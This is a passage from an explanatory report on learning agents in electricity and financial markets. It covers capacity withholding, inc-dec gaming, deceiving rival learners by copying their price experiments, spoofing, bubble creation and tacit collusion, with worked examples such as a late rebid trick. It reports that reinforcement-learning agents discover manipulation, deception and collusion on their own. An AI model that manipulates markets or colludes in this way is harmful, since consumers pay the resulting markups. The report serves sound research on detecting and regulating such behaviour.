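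Electricity market researchers have often used deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), a method that has a policy network and a critic, like the ASSUME tutorial's bidder. After an auction, the program moves the critic's profit estimate towards the actual profit, then shifts the policy's price in whichever direction the critic rates as more profitable. It also stores past auctions and keeps retraining on random samples of them. DDPG lets the program choose any price instead of picking from a coarse list, as Graf, Zobernig and colleagues (2021) explain in *Computational Performance of Deep Reinforcement Learning to find Nash Equilibria*.

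This changes what A's program has to discover. Suppose it offers the first unit at cost and can ask any price for the second:

| Price asked for the second unit | A's profit |
|---|---|
| below €30 | €600 |
| €31 | €550 |
| €32 | €600 |
| €40 | €1,000 |
| €89 | €3,450 |
| above €90 | €2,100 |

A program that starts near cost and tries only changes of a euro or two earns nothing extra from them, so it may keep bidding near cost. If it sometimes bids €20 more, it learns that higher bids earn more and can keep raising its price until C undercuts it at €90. Whether such an agent learns to withhold therefore depends partly on how large a price change its designers let it try.

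### One learner among honest rivals

Kell and colleagues tried DDPG on a simulation of the British market in 2018, with 60 companies and 1,085 power plants. In each run, one company or group of companies used DDPG while the rest offered at cost. The learners ranged from Ørsted, with 2.7 gigawatts (GW), to a group of six large companies with 46.9 GW. The researchers treated each group as a single agent, so the group results describe something closer to a merger than to cooperating rivals.

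The price limit was initially £600 per MWh, high enough to stand in for no limit. Prices began to rise, by about 25%, once the learner controlled more than about 10 GW, or 11% of the country's capacity. Beyond about 35% of capacity, the average price jumped from £70–100 to £170–220. These thresholds are rough because no learner controlled between 8.7 GW (RWE's capacity) and 14.8 GW (EDF's), or between 23.4 GW and 31.8 GW. The largest group mostly asked for either the maximum price or zero, much as A keeps one unit cheap and asks €89 for the other.

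When the researchers lowered the limit to £150, about twice the average price in 2018, the average price stayed between £60 and £80 regardless of the learner's size. For the largest group, it rose sharply only when the limit was above £190.

These numbers are hard to apply to real firms because the reward in the study's formula is the average market price, not the learner's profit. Kell and colleagues argue that the two are closely related, since an accepted offer earns more when the price is higher. But profit also depends on how much a firm sells, and withholding is costly because it reduces sales. Their learners may therefore have raised prices more readily than a profit-seeking company would. On the other hand, the learners could only set prices, not shut plants down.

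### Learning across linked markets

European sellers can offer the same plant in several markets, one after another, and a misleading offer in one market can raise profits in the next. In inc-dec gaming, a seller exploits a day-ahead market that doesn't account for a congested transmission line. Suppose the day-ahead price is €30 per MWh and a plant behind the line costs €35 per MWh to run. Its owner offers at €25 anyway and sells the output for €30. The grid operator then finds that the line can't carry all the power sold and lets some plant owners pay to cancel their deliveries. If the plant has few local rivals, its owner may have to pay only €20, and so keeps €10 per MWh without producing anything.

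A learning agent can discover inc-dec gaming unaided. In *Exploring Market Designs for Enhanced Flexibility Procurement with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zobernig, Fanta and colleagues (2025) trained an agent on a six-node network with a day-ahead market and a second market for relieving congestion. After about 1,000 repetitions of a simulated day, it earned 99.8% of the profit that an earlier study had calculated mathematically, mostly through inc-dec gaming. For a fair comparison, the researchers limited the agent to the choices available in the earlier study, which also narrowed its search.

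They then added two markets in which the operator buys standby capacity and the energy to balance the grid. A learner trained on all four markets at once earned considerably less than one trained first on the balancing markets, then on congestion, and finally on all of them together. The ordinary method had trouble connecting an early offer with profits three markets later, so the first learner learned a compromise strategy. In a final variant, the operator could also use standby capacity to relieve congestion. This gave the learner more ways to profit, but it bid more cautiously and earned slightly less, apparently because it could no longer tell which offers had produced its results.

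Learners can also respond to tougher competition in one market by bidding more aggressively in another. *Making the most of short-term flexibility in the balancing market* (Poplavskaya, Lago and colleagues, 2021) simulates a European reform that lets sellers without a standby contract offer balancing energy. These voluntary bids lowered the cost of balancing energy even when a few firms dominated the market. But the learners, whose expected earnings from energy had fallen, bid more strategically for the standby contracts.

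Real bidders have shifted their prices between these markets too. In 2018, Germany began considering energy prices when it awarded standby contracts. Capacity prices rose sharply and energy prices fell. Prices returned to normal soon after Germany dropped the rule in 2019.

### When the rivals are learning too

Experiments with several learning agents long predate deep learning in this field. In *Agent-Based Analysis of Capacity Withholding and Tacit Collusion in Electricity Markets*, Tellidou and Bakirtzis (2007) simulated two and then eight generators on a two-node grid. Each generator used a version of Q-learning to choose both a quantity and a price, so it could withhold capacity by offering less or by asking a higher price. The generators learned to keep prices high together, even under competitive conditions.

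*Co-Learning Patterns As Emergent Market Phenomena* (Li and Tesfatsion, 2010) compared the two kinds of withholding on a five-node grid. Sellers that learned alongside each other earned substantially more than sellers that made random offers subject only to a break-even rule. The random sellers also often asked for more than cost, so high offers alone don't explain the difference. Li and Tesfatsion attribute it to the learners' offers becoming correlated. The learners also did much better when the researchers tuned each one's settings to its own plant and its rivals.

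Asking high prices was usually much more profitable than hiding capacity, as it is for A. This is mildly reassuring, because Li and Tesfatsion consider high offers easier to monitor than hidden capacity.

Results like these may reflect the learning method more than the market. The Q update works well only if an option keeps earning roughly what it earned before, which may not happen when rivals are learning too. If B's program happens to ask €89 in an hour when A offers at cost, A earns €4,140, and its program attributes that profit to offering at cost. An hour later B is back at €30, and the same offer earns A €600. A's program can't distinguish a change in B's behaviour from a change in demand, and B's program has the same limitation with A. This problem, called non-stationarity, can lead programs to make offers that no well-informed firm would make, so a simulated markup may be a learning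 error.

Renshaw-Whitman, Zobernig and colleagues (2024), in *Non-stationarity in multiagent reinforcement learning in electricity market simulation*, used two measures to test whether learning programs had settled on their best offers. The first is the gap between the profit a program expects and the profit it gets. The second, the optimality deficit, is the extra profit it could make by switching to its best offer while its rivals kept theirs. In a Nash equilibrium, every deficit is zero. A lone learner choosing among 30 offers brought both measures close to zero. When three identical learners competed, they came to predict their profits accurately but still had a positive deficit, so they had settled on offers that were not their best.

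DDPG had the same weakness. A DDPG agent did well as a monopolist and against a rival that always offered at cost, but two DDPG agents competing with each other failed to reach the equilibrium. In a market where firms chose both price and quantity, two DDPG agents made larger profits than two agents trained by a method that copes better with learning rivals, so the DDPG simulation would have overstated the scope for strategic bidding.

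That better method is a multi-agent version of DDPG in which the critic receives every agent's bids during training, as in the ASSUME tutorial. Renshaw-Whitman and colleagues recommend it, along with checking the optimality deficit instead of trusting a flat learning curve. Some current simulations use multi-agent DDPG, including the one in *A Reinforcement Learning-based Transmission Expansion Framework Considering Strategic Bidding in Electricity Markets* (2026).

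Renshaw-Whitman and colleagues prove that, with a finite list of offers, such a critic eventually learns the true profit from every combination if the agents keep trying them all. They conclude that the method is sure to reach a Nash equilibrium, but knowing the profits may not be enough. A and B could both know what every pair of offers earns and still each hold out for the other to raise the price.

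The remedy is also more practical for researchers than for traders, because a real firm usually can't train on its rivals' confidential bids. If companies deploy learning agents, many of those agents will therefore learn independently and have this flaw. A markup produced by two such agents is a poor guide to what rational firms would do, but consumers would still have to pay it. This matters more if market participants are increasingly experimenting with learning-based bidding, as *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (2026) reports.

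Careful tuning can make independent learners more reliable. Graf and colleagues tested DDPG in auctions simple enough to solve by hand, with and without limits on each firm's capacity. With the best settings, up to 99% of runs reached the equilibrium, but choices such as how the program scaled its data and stored past results changed how competitive the agents were. Researchers can identify the best settings this way only if they already know the equilibrium, which they usually don't in a realistic market.

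Researchers can test whether trained agents are close to an equilibrium without knowing the equilibrium in advance. Xu, Jing and Pan (2026), in *A Dual-Positive Monotone Parameterization for Multi-Segment Bids and a Validity Assessment Framework*, freeze every agent except one, retrain that one, and measure how much more it can earn. In their simulation of a 39-node grid, the largest gain was 1.266% and the average about 0.2%, so by this test the agents were close to an equilibrium. But the retraining uses the same algorithm, so it will miss any more profitable strategy that the algorithm can't find.

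Real offers often consist of several steps with rising prices. Some learning programs enforce this order by sorting the network's output prices, but many different outputs then lead to the same offer, which distorts the feedback the network learns from. In a test with a single learner, programs that used sorting or similar fixes settled at stable-looking profits about 31% to 33% below the maximum. A method that builds in the rising prices from the start came within about 3% of the maximum. Learning errors can therefore lead researchers to underestimate opportunities for strategic bidding as well as overestimate them.

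Brock, Gadipudi and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Arbitrage in Electricity Markets*, found withholding in a setting where non-stationarity is an unlikely explanation. They simulated 48 identical batteries and varied the number of owners from one to 48. All the batteries started with a policy that minimised the system's fuel costs, and each owner then trained its batteries for revenue. A single owner learned to charge and discharge more slowly, which preserved the price differences that batteries profit from. The more owners there were, the closer the outcome came to that of the cost-minimising policy.

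For a simplified price curve, Brock and colleagues prove that all the owners are in effect maximizing the same function, so their adjustments can't cycle endlessly. A more realistic curve lacks that guarantee but gave almost the same results. However, the researchers used the simulator's equations to calculate which changes would raise revenue, rather than having the owners learn by trial and error. The study therefore shows where the pursuit of profit leads, but not whether a bidder in a real market would reach that outcome.

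Generators that learn by trial and error can learn to ask for more than their costs without being told to. *PowerMarketJax* (Pan, Qin and colleagues, 2026) simulated 66 British generators, each of which learned only from its own profits. In the day-ahead market, they learned to ask about 1.5 times their marginal cost. When the researchers varied one generator's markup and left the others alone, it earned the most at around 1.5 to 1.7 times cost, close to the learned markup. All the generators could have earned more by asking twice their cost together, but none could discover that on its own.

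In the balancing market, where a generator that raises its price can quickly lose sales to a rival, the same learning methods brought offers back down to between 1.04 and 1.40 times cost. Pan and colleagues warn against treating any of these results as equilibria or as forecasts of real participants' behaviour.

They also simulated aggregators that use batteries to relieve crowded local lines for a network operator. These learners kept their prices near the minimum. A small increase lost them sales, much as A's €31 offer did, and in some set-ups only a price about 3.2 times the minimum would have paid off. The learners instead earned more by planning battery charging that added to the flow on the crowded line. With 24 aggregators, the operator had to buy relief in 18.7% of periods instead of 5.0%.

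## Can one agent mislead the other agents in a market?

Withholding raises the price even if every rival knows about it. An agent can also profit by distorting what its rivals learn or expect, so that they choose different prices. This needs no spare capacity, but it works only on rivals that draw conclusions from what they see.

### Corrupting a rival's experiments

A learning agent has to try different prices to find out which earn more. *Deception in Nash Equilibrium Seeking* (Tang, Javed and colleagues, 2024) shows that a competitor who knows the pattern of these trials can corrupt their results.

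In the main example, two firms sell competing products to buyers who together always purchase 100 units. Each unit costs either firm 30 to make. Buyers prefer firm 1's product, and firm 2 sells five units for every 1 that its price is below firm 1's. Neither firm knows how sales depend on prices. Each firm moves its price slightly up and down in a regular rhythm, checks whether profits are higher when the price is up or down, and shifts its average price in the more profitable direction. The firms use different rhythms, so each can pick out the effect of its own price changes. Prices settle near the Nash equilibrium, at 43.3 for firm 1 and 36.7 for firm 2.

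Suppose firm 2 learns the rhythm of firm 1's price changes and adds a smaller copy of it to its own price. When firm 1 tries a higher price, firm 2's price also rises, so firm 1 loses fewer customers than it otherwise would. The table shows what firm 1 observes if firm 2 copies 79% of each change.

| Price firm 1 tries | Its profit if firm 2 stays at 36.7 | Its profit if firm 2 copies 79% of the change |
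|---|---|---|
| 42.3 | 884 | 835 |
| 43.3 | 889 | 889 |
| 44.3 | 884 | 941 |

Firm 1 would correctly learn that 43.3 is its best price if firm 2 didn't copy the rhythm, but with the copying, it learns to keep raising its price until it reaches 58.3. Firm 2 doesn't need to know anything about demand. It sets a profit target and copies more of the rhythm when its profit is below the target and less when it is above. With a target of 1,000, it ends up copying 79% of the rhythm.

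| | Both honest | Firm 2 aims for 500 | Firm 2 aims for 1,000 | Each deceives the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm 1's price | 43.3 | 50.0 | 58.3 | 69.8 |
| Firm 2's price | 36.7 | 40.0 | 44.1 | 55.8 |
| Firm 1's profit | 889 | 1,000 | 828 | 1,200 |
| Firm 2's profit | 222 | 500 | 1,000 | 1,800 |
| Buyers pay | 4,111 | 4,500 | 4,828 | 6,000 |

If firm 2's target is between 222 and 889, the victim also earns more than it would under honest competition. Tang and colleagues call this "benevolent deception", but the buyers pay for both firms' gains, and they pay most when each firm deceives the other.

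Firm 2 never says anything false, and it actually sells at every price it charges. Firm 1 still acts as if its customers were more loyal than they are, which is the behavioural sign of a false belief.

In a market with more than two firms, a bystander can gain more than the deceiver. *Deception in Oligopoly Games via Adaptive Nash Seeking Systems* (Tang, Krstic and Poveda, 2025) extends the method to any number of firms and finds that a firm with a more desirable product has more influence as a deceiver. In the paper's three-firm example, firm 1 misleads firm 3 into charging more, which raises firm 1's profit to 1,200. The paper puts firm 1's profit without deception at 951, but one coefficient it uses for firm 3 doesn't match its own formula. With the correct coefficient, that profit is about 1,071, and the deception raises firm 3's price from about 55 to 62. The profit of firm 2, which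 only responds to the other two prices, rises from about 1,261 to 1,444, and firm 3's profit also rises slightly.

### When this kind of deception fails

The deceiver needs accurate information about the rhythm of the victim's price changes. If its copy of that rhythm is a quarter of a cycle early or late, the effect disappears, and with a somewhat larger error it pushes the victim's price in the opposite direction to the one intended. In the 2025 version, the deceiver must also know how large the victim's price changes are.

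Deception can also fail if the deceiver seeks too much profit. In the two-firm example, firm 2 can in principle reach any profit target, but the higher the target, the closer prices must start to their final values in order to settle. Other markets have a ceiling on the deceiver's profit, and aiming above it may make prices unstable. In the 2025 model, prices are sure to settle if there is only one deceiver and it copies a fixed share, below 100%, of the victim's changes.

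A few markets are immune to this manipulation. When firm 2 copies firm 1, firm 1's measurement of the effect of its own price also includes the effect of firm 2's price. If both effects are zero at the same prices, firm 1 stops where it would have stopped without the copying. This is rare, and it cannot happen in the two-firm example, whatever the costs or demand.

Randomness offers more practical protection. Tang and colleagues compare the rhythm to a secret key in cryptography and point out that the same principle applies to learners that explore at random. A rival can't copy random price changes in advance without knowing the random numbers behind them, so a bidder that adds random noise to its offers, like the one in the ASSUME tutorial, is harder to deceive. That protection is lost if the numbers leak, perhaps through a software company that serves both firms.

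A learner with a strong performance guarantee can still be manipulated together with other learners. One such guarantee, no swap regret, means that in the long run the learner could not have done noticeably better by consistently replacing one of its choices with another. *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (2026) proves that a third player can jointly manipulate two learners that both have this guarantee. In its example, each learner tries to match the third player's choice of 0 or 1, while the third player profits whenever the learners disagree. Testing bidding programs one at a time could miss this weakness.

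### A local market where the utility sets the price

In a local energy market, households with solar panels or batteries sell spare electricity to their neighbours. *VAE-GAN Based Price Manipulation in Coordinated Local Energy Markets* (Mukherjee, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) simulates one such market with 20 households and another with 100. Each household uses multi-agent DDPG to learn when to buy, sell or do nothing. The market shares out spare electricity in proportion to need, and the grid covers any shortage or takes any surplus.

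The manipulator in this study is the utility or local grid operator, which sets the prices. It trains a neural network on real prices until the network can generate realistic-looking false ones. Households then pay the higher of the true and false prices when they buy, and receive the lower when they sell. Mukherjee and colleagues assume that the utility knows each household's demand, generation and storage.

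The table gives the average result per household over 48 hours. A negative number means that the household paid more than it earned.

| Household has | 20 households: true prices | 20 households: manipulated | 100 households: true prices | 100 households: manipulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither panels nor battery | −€14.08 | −€27.87 | −€14.28 | −€28.22 |
| battery only | −€5.40 | −€13.31 | €0.69 | −€7.51 |
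| panels only | €3.29 | €1.06 | €8.03 | €7.08 |
| panels and battery | €3.04 | €0.64 | €8.01 | €6.99 |

Households with neither panels nor a battery lost the most. They bought as much electricity as before but paid almost twice as much for it. They were overcharged, and would have lost the same amount if they had known about it. The pricing rule guarantees that nobody gains from a false price, so the study shows how the losses are distributed but couldn't have found that the manipulation failed.

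There is some evidence that false prices also changed what households did. In the larger market, households with only a small battery did nothing 7.7% of the time rather than 4.0%. But the effect was small, and Mukherjee and colleagues gave the households no way to detect or resist the manipulation. A real household could compare its bill with published wholesale prices, or with what a neighbour was paid for the same hour.

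### Cheating on small grids

Marufu (2017), in *Robust and Cheating-Resilient Power Auctioning on Resource Constrained Smart Micro-grids*, a doctoral thesis from the University of Cape Town, considers small grids with cheap devices and unreliable communications. Households there trade through a continuous double auction, in which buyers and sellers can post offers at any time and a trade happens as soon as two offers match. Software agents do the bidding. Marufu describes four ways to cheat:

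- **Downgrading a victim's strategy.** The cheat infects other agents with malicious code that replaces their adaptive bidding strategy with a near-random one. The code can switch back and forth to avoid attention.
- **Taking turns in a group.** Some bidding strategies earn extra only when few agents use them. The members of a group coordinate in secret so that only a few use such a strategy at once.
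- **Stealing private prices.** Malicious code sends the cheat the highest price each buyer would pay and the lowest each seller would accept.
- **Feeding victims false information.** Malicious code shows a buyer's agent a higher competing bid than really exists, for example, or changes the settings that control how it learns.

Three of these require breaking into other people's software, so a profit-seeking agent that can only place offers could not learn them. Group coordination is the exception, and it needs a private channel between the members.

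As a defence, Marufu proposes "sentinel" agents that watch the trading agents and reprimand those that cheat. The sentinels look for unusual numbers of messages and for a fall in allocative efficiency, the share of possible gains from trade that the auction achieves. Marufu estimates how much computing and communication this would take but leaves simulating the auction to future work, so it isn't known how many cheats the sentinels would catch or how many honest agents they would accuse.

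The thesis gives reasons to expect mixed results. A permanent downgrade lowers efficiency enough to be easy to spot, but one that switches on and off is harder to notice. Cheats who communicate over a separate channel add no messages to the auction. Lower efficiency also doesn't identify the culprit, because in most of these attacks the victims are the ones who bid badly.

### Spoofing and bubbles in finance

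Financial exchanges usually publish an order book, a list of open offers to buy and sell. In spoofing, a trader places orders it means to cancel. A spoofer who wants to buy cheaply might post large sell orders just above the current price. Other traders take these orders as a sign that the price is about to fall and lower their own offers. The spoofer then buys from them and cancels the sell orders.

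Software can discover manipulative strategies by itself. *TradeGauntlet* (2026), which evaluates controls on autonomous trading agents, cites work in which Byrd trained a trading agent that discovered spoofing and a recogniser that discouraged it. *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (2026) cites a 2020 study by Mizuta in which a genetic algorithm discovered a pump-and-dump scheme. The algorithm, which repeatedly varies its most successful strategies, drove up the price in an artificial market where other agents followed trends, and then sold.

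Several agents can mislead others by acting together. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) studies a market with a few well-informed speculators and many trend-followers, who buy when prices rise and sell when they fall. The speculators buy at the same time, the price rises, and the trend-followers push it up further. The speculators then sell to them. The scheme also works in reverse, driving the price too low.

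This is hard to coordinate. Once the bubble is large, each speculator would rather sell before the others do. If no large bubble forms, the others have little way to punish a speculator who deviates. In simulations, speculators trained by reinforcement learning with a planning component nevertheless found such strategies without communicating. Planning matters because a speculator has to buy at an unattractive price now to profit from what the trend-followers do later. When trend-following was strong, the speculators settled on creating bubbles and exploiting them. Goldstein (2026), who worked on the study with Dou, describes the reversals as crash-like.

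### Which of these tricks would work in electricity?

Spoofing is difficult in a power auction because a seller whose offer wins has to deliver the electricity or pay for the shortfall, and meters record how much it delivered. Where offers are confidential, as in New York, rivals also have no order book that could mislead them. Europe's continuous intraday markets, where companies trade electricity until shortly before delivery, have order books, so false orders could mislead traders there much as they do in financial markets.

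However, meter readings can be checked only against the final offer. In Australia, the operator bases its published forecasts on offers that sellers can still change. Suppose the three-firm market worked this way and firm C needed three hours to start its plant. In the afternoon, A offers both its units at cost, so the forecast evening price is €30. C can't make money below €90, so it leaves its plant off. Just before delivery, A raises its second unit's offer to the €1,000 limit. Demand is 100 MW, and with C off, the operator needs 20 MW from that unit, which sets the price at €1,000. A sells 50 MW in total and earns 50 × €980 = €49,000, compared with the €3,450 it earned by asking €89 while C was available. A delivers everything it sold, so its meter readings look normal.

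As with false outage reports, the trick keeps working on C only if A's early offers are honest on most evenings. The calculation also leaves out the risk from Australia's ban on misleading bids.

The bubble strategy depends on buying something, holding it and selling it later. Most electricity can't be traded this way because it has to be used when it is generated, and batteries can store only a little. Forward contracts, which fix a price before delivery, are more exposed because traders can buy and resell them for months. A bubble in these contracts would have to end by delivery, when the price again depends on how much electricity people use and which plants can run.

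Corrupting a rival's learning looks harder in a power auction than in Tang and colleagues' model, even though the same few firms meet every hour or even every five minutes. In the model, a firm that raises its price slightly always loses a few sales. But in a power auction, a program often learns little from small price changes even if nobody interferes, as with A's offers near cost. A deceiver would have to copy much larger changes to mislead it, and would lose some of its own sales by doing so.

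## Can learning agents keep prices high together without communicating?

When demand is 100 MW, firm A can raise the price alone. On a quiet night, when demand is only 50 MW, either A or B could meet all of it. If one asks €89, the other can take the whole market by asking €88. A high price therefore lasts only if neither firm undercuts the other. They may hold back without communicating if each expects a price cut now to start a price war later. Economists call this tacit collusion.

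### When does undercutting stop paying?

Suppose both firms ask €89 in the quiet hour and the operator splits demand equally between equal offers. Their costs are still €20 and €30 per MWh.

| | A's hourly profit | B's hourly profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both ask €89 and sell 25 MW each | €1,725 | €1,475 |
| The firm undercuts at €88 and sells all 50 MW | €3,400 | €2,900 |
| Price war | €450 | €0 |

In the price war, B is willing to sell at its cost of €30, so A asks €29 and serves everybody.

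If there were only one auction, each firm would undercut. But the auction repeats every hour, so A has to weigh an extra €1,675 now against losing €1,275 in each hour of the price war that follows. The comparison depends on A's discount factor δ, which is the value A places now on a euro it will earn in the next auction. If the price war would never end, A does best to keep asking €89 when

1,725/(1 − δ) ≥ 3,400 + 450 × δ/(1 − δ)

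The left side is the value of earning €1,725 every hour forever, and the right side is the value of undercutting for one hour and then facing an endless price war. The condition holds when δ is at least (3,400 − 1,725)/(3,400 − 450), or about 0.57. B's threshold is about 0.49. A must put more weight on future profit because it is the lower-cost producer, so a price war hurts it less.

Even a two-hour price war would deter A if δ is above about 0.75, though a one-hour war would not. A firm that discounts the future by 10% a year has an hourly δ of about 0.99999, so real firms are easily patient enough. B may find it harder to notice the price cut. If B took a day to react, A would gain €40,200 before the war began, and the war would have to last at least 32 hours to cancel that gain. B might also mistake its lost sales for a fall in demand.

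The firms still have to arrive at such an arrangement. The calculation doesn't determine whether they should choose €89 or €60, or how long a price war should last. People could agree on these terms in a meeting, which would be illegal, but learning programs would have to find them by trial and error.

### Two programs that learned to punish price cuts

The modern debate began with an experiment in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020), in which pairs of Q-learning programs set prices for two competing products. Each program chose from 15 prices, ranging from slightly below the competitive level to slightly above the monopoly level, where the two firms' combined profit is highest. It based each choice only on the two prices from the previous round. Each program therefore had to learn 3,375 profit estimates, one for each of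 the 15 prices in each of the 225 (15 × 15) possible situations.

The programs chose at random to begin with and gradually stopped experimenting. A run normally ended once neither program had changed its preferred price in any situation for 100,000 rounds. The researchers repeated this 1,000 times for each combination of settings and measured the outcome by the profit gain:

profit gain = (profit − competitive profit)/(monopoly profit − competitive profit)

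On a scale where 0% is full competition and 100% is perfect collusion, the programs' average gain was between 70% and 90%, depending on how fast they learned and how much they experimented.

High profits alone would not have shown collusion, since the programs might have failed to learn that cutting prices would raise their profits. Calvano and colleagues point to an earlier simulation by Waltman and Kaymak (2008), in which programs without memory held back more output than programs with it. A program without memory can't punish a rival, so the resulting high prices look like a learning error.

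The researchers therefore forced one of the trained programs to cut its price for a single round. The rival cut its price in the next round, and both then climbed back to their old prices, mostly within five to seven rounds. In more than 95% of cases, the price war made the original cut unprofitable. After a small forced cut, both programs, including the one that had been forced, went even lower in the next round, which they would not have done if they were merely drifting back to their usual prices.

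None of the programs learned the textbook strategy of answering a price cut with an endless price war. Calvano and colleagues explain that a program that experiments at random would sooner or later start such a war by accident, and both programs would then be stuck in it.

Collusion should be impossible with a discount factor of 0.35 or when the programs have no memory. In the first case, the profit gain fell from over 80% to 16%, and much of what remained could have come from the coarse list of prices. In the second, the programs also priced almost competitively. The gain shrank with more competitors, but was still 64% with three firms and 56% with four.

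### Four generators on a small grid

These programs could see each other's prices and faced no transmission constraints. Power auctions are more complicated. In *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets*, Seredyński and Tsaousoglou tested whether generators could still learn to collude when they saw only the resulting local prices, their own output and their own profit.

Their four generators had a combined capacity of 157 MW and served a seven-node grid. Demand was fixed at 66, 85 or 96 MW, the generators' costs were identical, moderately different or very different, and the limits on the lines either applied or didn't. These combinations gave 18 market environments, and the generators trained for 100,000 auctions in each. Every generator learned a single number, which set how steeply its asking price rose above its true cost as it produced more. The training method was closely related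 to DDPG, with critics that could use information from the whole market during training.

Without line limits, prices were only modestly above the competitive level, which is unsurprising because any three of the generators could meet even the highest demand. With line limits, prices rose much further, especially when demand was high and the generators' costs were similar. But full lines give generators market power even without collusion, so Seredyński and Tsaousoglou selected three cases with line limits for closer testing. In these cases, behaviour had settled enough to test, the generators were not all bidding the maximum, and at least one of them could have gained in the short run by changing its offer.

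| | Low demand, very different costs | Low demand, moderately different costs | Medium demand, very different costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did rivals punish a generator that undercut? | Yes, all three | Yes, two of three | No |
| Did bids fall consistently without memory and foresight? | No | No | No |
| Did the punishment then disappear? | Yes | Yes | There was none |
| Did repeated undercutting pay at first and then backfire? | Yes | Yes | No |

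In the first test, the researchers forced one generator to make the offer that would earn it the most in the current auction, given its rivals' latest offers. In the two low-demand cases, rivals responded by lowering their offers, which cut into the deviator's profit, and later returned to their old behaviour. In one of these cases, one rival hardly reacted. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou suggest that it was free-riding, since the other two could punish the deviator without it. In the medium-demand case, no rival retaliated, and the deviator kept its gains.

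For the second test, they retrained the generators with very little memory and almost no concern for future profit. They expected this to make bids more competitive, but bids did not consistently fall. The punishment did disappear, and they count this as support for collusion in the two low-demand cases. That seems generous, because a program that can't remember being undercut can't respond to it, whatever was keeping prices high. It is more telling that bids stayed high without the punishment. In the experiment by Calvano and colleagues, most of the extra profit disappeared when the programs lacked either memory or concern for future profit. On this grid, the line limits seem to account for much of the price, as Seredyński and Tsaousoglou acknowledge.

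The third test started from the learned offers and let each generator in turn switch to whichever offer was most profitable at that moment. In the low-demand cases, switching raised profits at first, but they generally fell below their earlier level as the other generators followed. The generators had been passing up short-run gains that would have cost them money later. This result alone doesn't establish restraint, because learners can also miss profits by failing to find their best offers, as the competing learners studied by Renshaw-Whitman and colleagues did. Restraint is the better explanation here mainly because rivals punished the undercutting in the first test.

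Two of the three cases fit tacit collusion, at least in part, while the grid better explains the third. Prices were above the competitive level in all three, and a regulator who looked only at prices could not have told them apart.

The two-out-of-three figure also isn't an estimate of how often learning generators collude, because the researchers picked the most suspicious of 18 environments, on a grid adapted from one designed to make strong collusion possible. They call their results an alarm bell and don't consider them conclusive.

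### Would it happen outside a simulation?

One objection is that learning takes too long. With mid-range settings, the programs in the experiment by Calvano and colleagues needed about 850,000 rounds to settle, which would take eight years of five-minute auctions or 97 years of hourly ones. Even the 100,000 auctions in the grid study would take almost a year at five-minute intervals, and demand, costs and power lines would have to stay the same throughout.

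This objection is weaker than it looks. Calvano and colleagues report that prices start rising long before the programs' strategies settle, and a firm could train its software in a simulator before using it. Agents built on language models may need even less practice because they already know something about pricing. But a program trained in a simulator has learned to cooperate with simulated rivals, and real ones may respond differently.

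Changing conditions make collusion harder, though not impossible. When Calvano and colleagues let demand vary at random, the profit gain fell from 85% to 80%, and to 70% with larger swings. Random swings in demand leave the best long-run strategy roughly the same, but a new power line or an update to a rival's software may change it.

Most of these experiments also use very similar programs. *Beyond Human Intervention* (2025) finds that when competing agents have different settings, it is difficult for all of them to earn more than the competitive profit. Real firms would not choose identical settings unless they bought the same software. They also can't train their agents with critics that use data from the whole market, as the four generators did.

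The results don't seem to depend on simple tables of estimates. *By Fair Means or Foul* (2024) finds that agents trained with two neural-network methods, PPO and DQN, can also charge more than the competitive price without being told to. How a program experiments may matter more. In *Algorithmic Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues reply to the economists Asker, Fershtman and Pakes. They trace the difference between the two groups' results to whether the algorithms explore randomly or mechanically, and maintain that random exploration leads to genuine collusion.

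### Petrol stations in Germany and Perth

Some of the best evidence from real markets comes from petrol stations, whose prices are public. Pricing software became widely available to German stations in 2017, but nobody published a list of the stations that bought it. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) therefore looked for abrupt changes in how often each station changed its prices, how fast it reacted to competitors, and how it responded to oil prices and to the weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these changed sharply within four weeks. About a fifth of stations qualified, mostly in the summer of 2017.

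Stations that buy software may also differ in other ways, such as facing growing local demand. To reduce this problem, the researchers used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted the software to predict whether a given station would. A brand's headquarters may subsidise new technology for reasons that have little to do with conditions at any one station.

*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023), by two of the study's authors, puts the average increase in margins at roughly 15%. (The figures of 9% and 29% that the AEMC staff quote come from a 2020 draft.) Stations without local competitors saw no increase. If the software had merely predicted customers' behaviour better, it should have helped these stations too. In areas with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted the software, and were then almost 40% higher than in areas where none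 had.

Where every station had adopted pricing software, stations became more likely to answer a rival's price cut with an immediate cut, but no more likely to follow a price rise. This resembles the punishment that Calvano and colleagues saw, but there is another explanation. Brown and MacKay (2023), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, show that fast automated pricing can support high prices without the usual collusive strategies. If a rival's software will match any price cut within minutes, a cut wins hardly any customers, so firms have little reason to make one.

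In their model, prices can rise even if only one firm has the faster technology. The German finding that partial adoption had no effect counts against this version of the model, but not against the version in which every firm has fast software. The stations may also have bought the same software, which could have coordinated their prices directly. Clark and Ershov point out that nobody outside the companies can observe which software each station uses.

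People can collude tacitly too. *Learning to Coordinate* (Byrne and de Roos, 2019) studied 15 years of prices from every petrol station in Perth, Australia. Over about three years, the dominant companies led price increases and tried pricing patterns that their rivals could recognise and follow. According to AEMC staff, BP was the leader, and the coordination raised margins by up to 57% between 2010 and 2015.

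A rule meant to help shoppers, which let Perth's petrol stations set only one price a day, may have made it easier for them to coordinate. Byrne says in UNSW Business School's *How petrol retailers coordinate prices to increase profits* that Perth reached its new pricing pattern much faster than Melbourne, where retailers spent almost five years in a dispute over when in the day to change prices. Three years of daily prices is only about 1,100 rounds, so human managers needed far less practice than the Q-learning programs did. Because people can coordinate too, the prices they set aren't necessarily a competitive benchmark for judging prices set by software.

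### Why electricity may be more vulnerable

Australia's power market has most of the conditions that help rivals collude, according to *Addressing the risk of algorithmic collusion*, an AEMC staff research paper. A megawatt-hour is the same whoever produces it, so sellers compete almost entirely on price. The ten largest generating companies produced nearly 80% of the electricity in 2023. New competitors face high upfront costs, a shortage of sites near transmission lines, and projects that can take more than three years. Consumers barely respond to wholesale prices, so sellers lose little demand by raising them.

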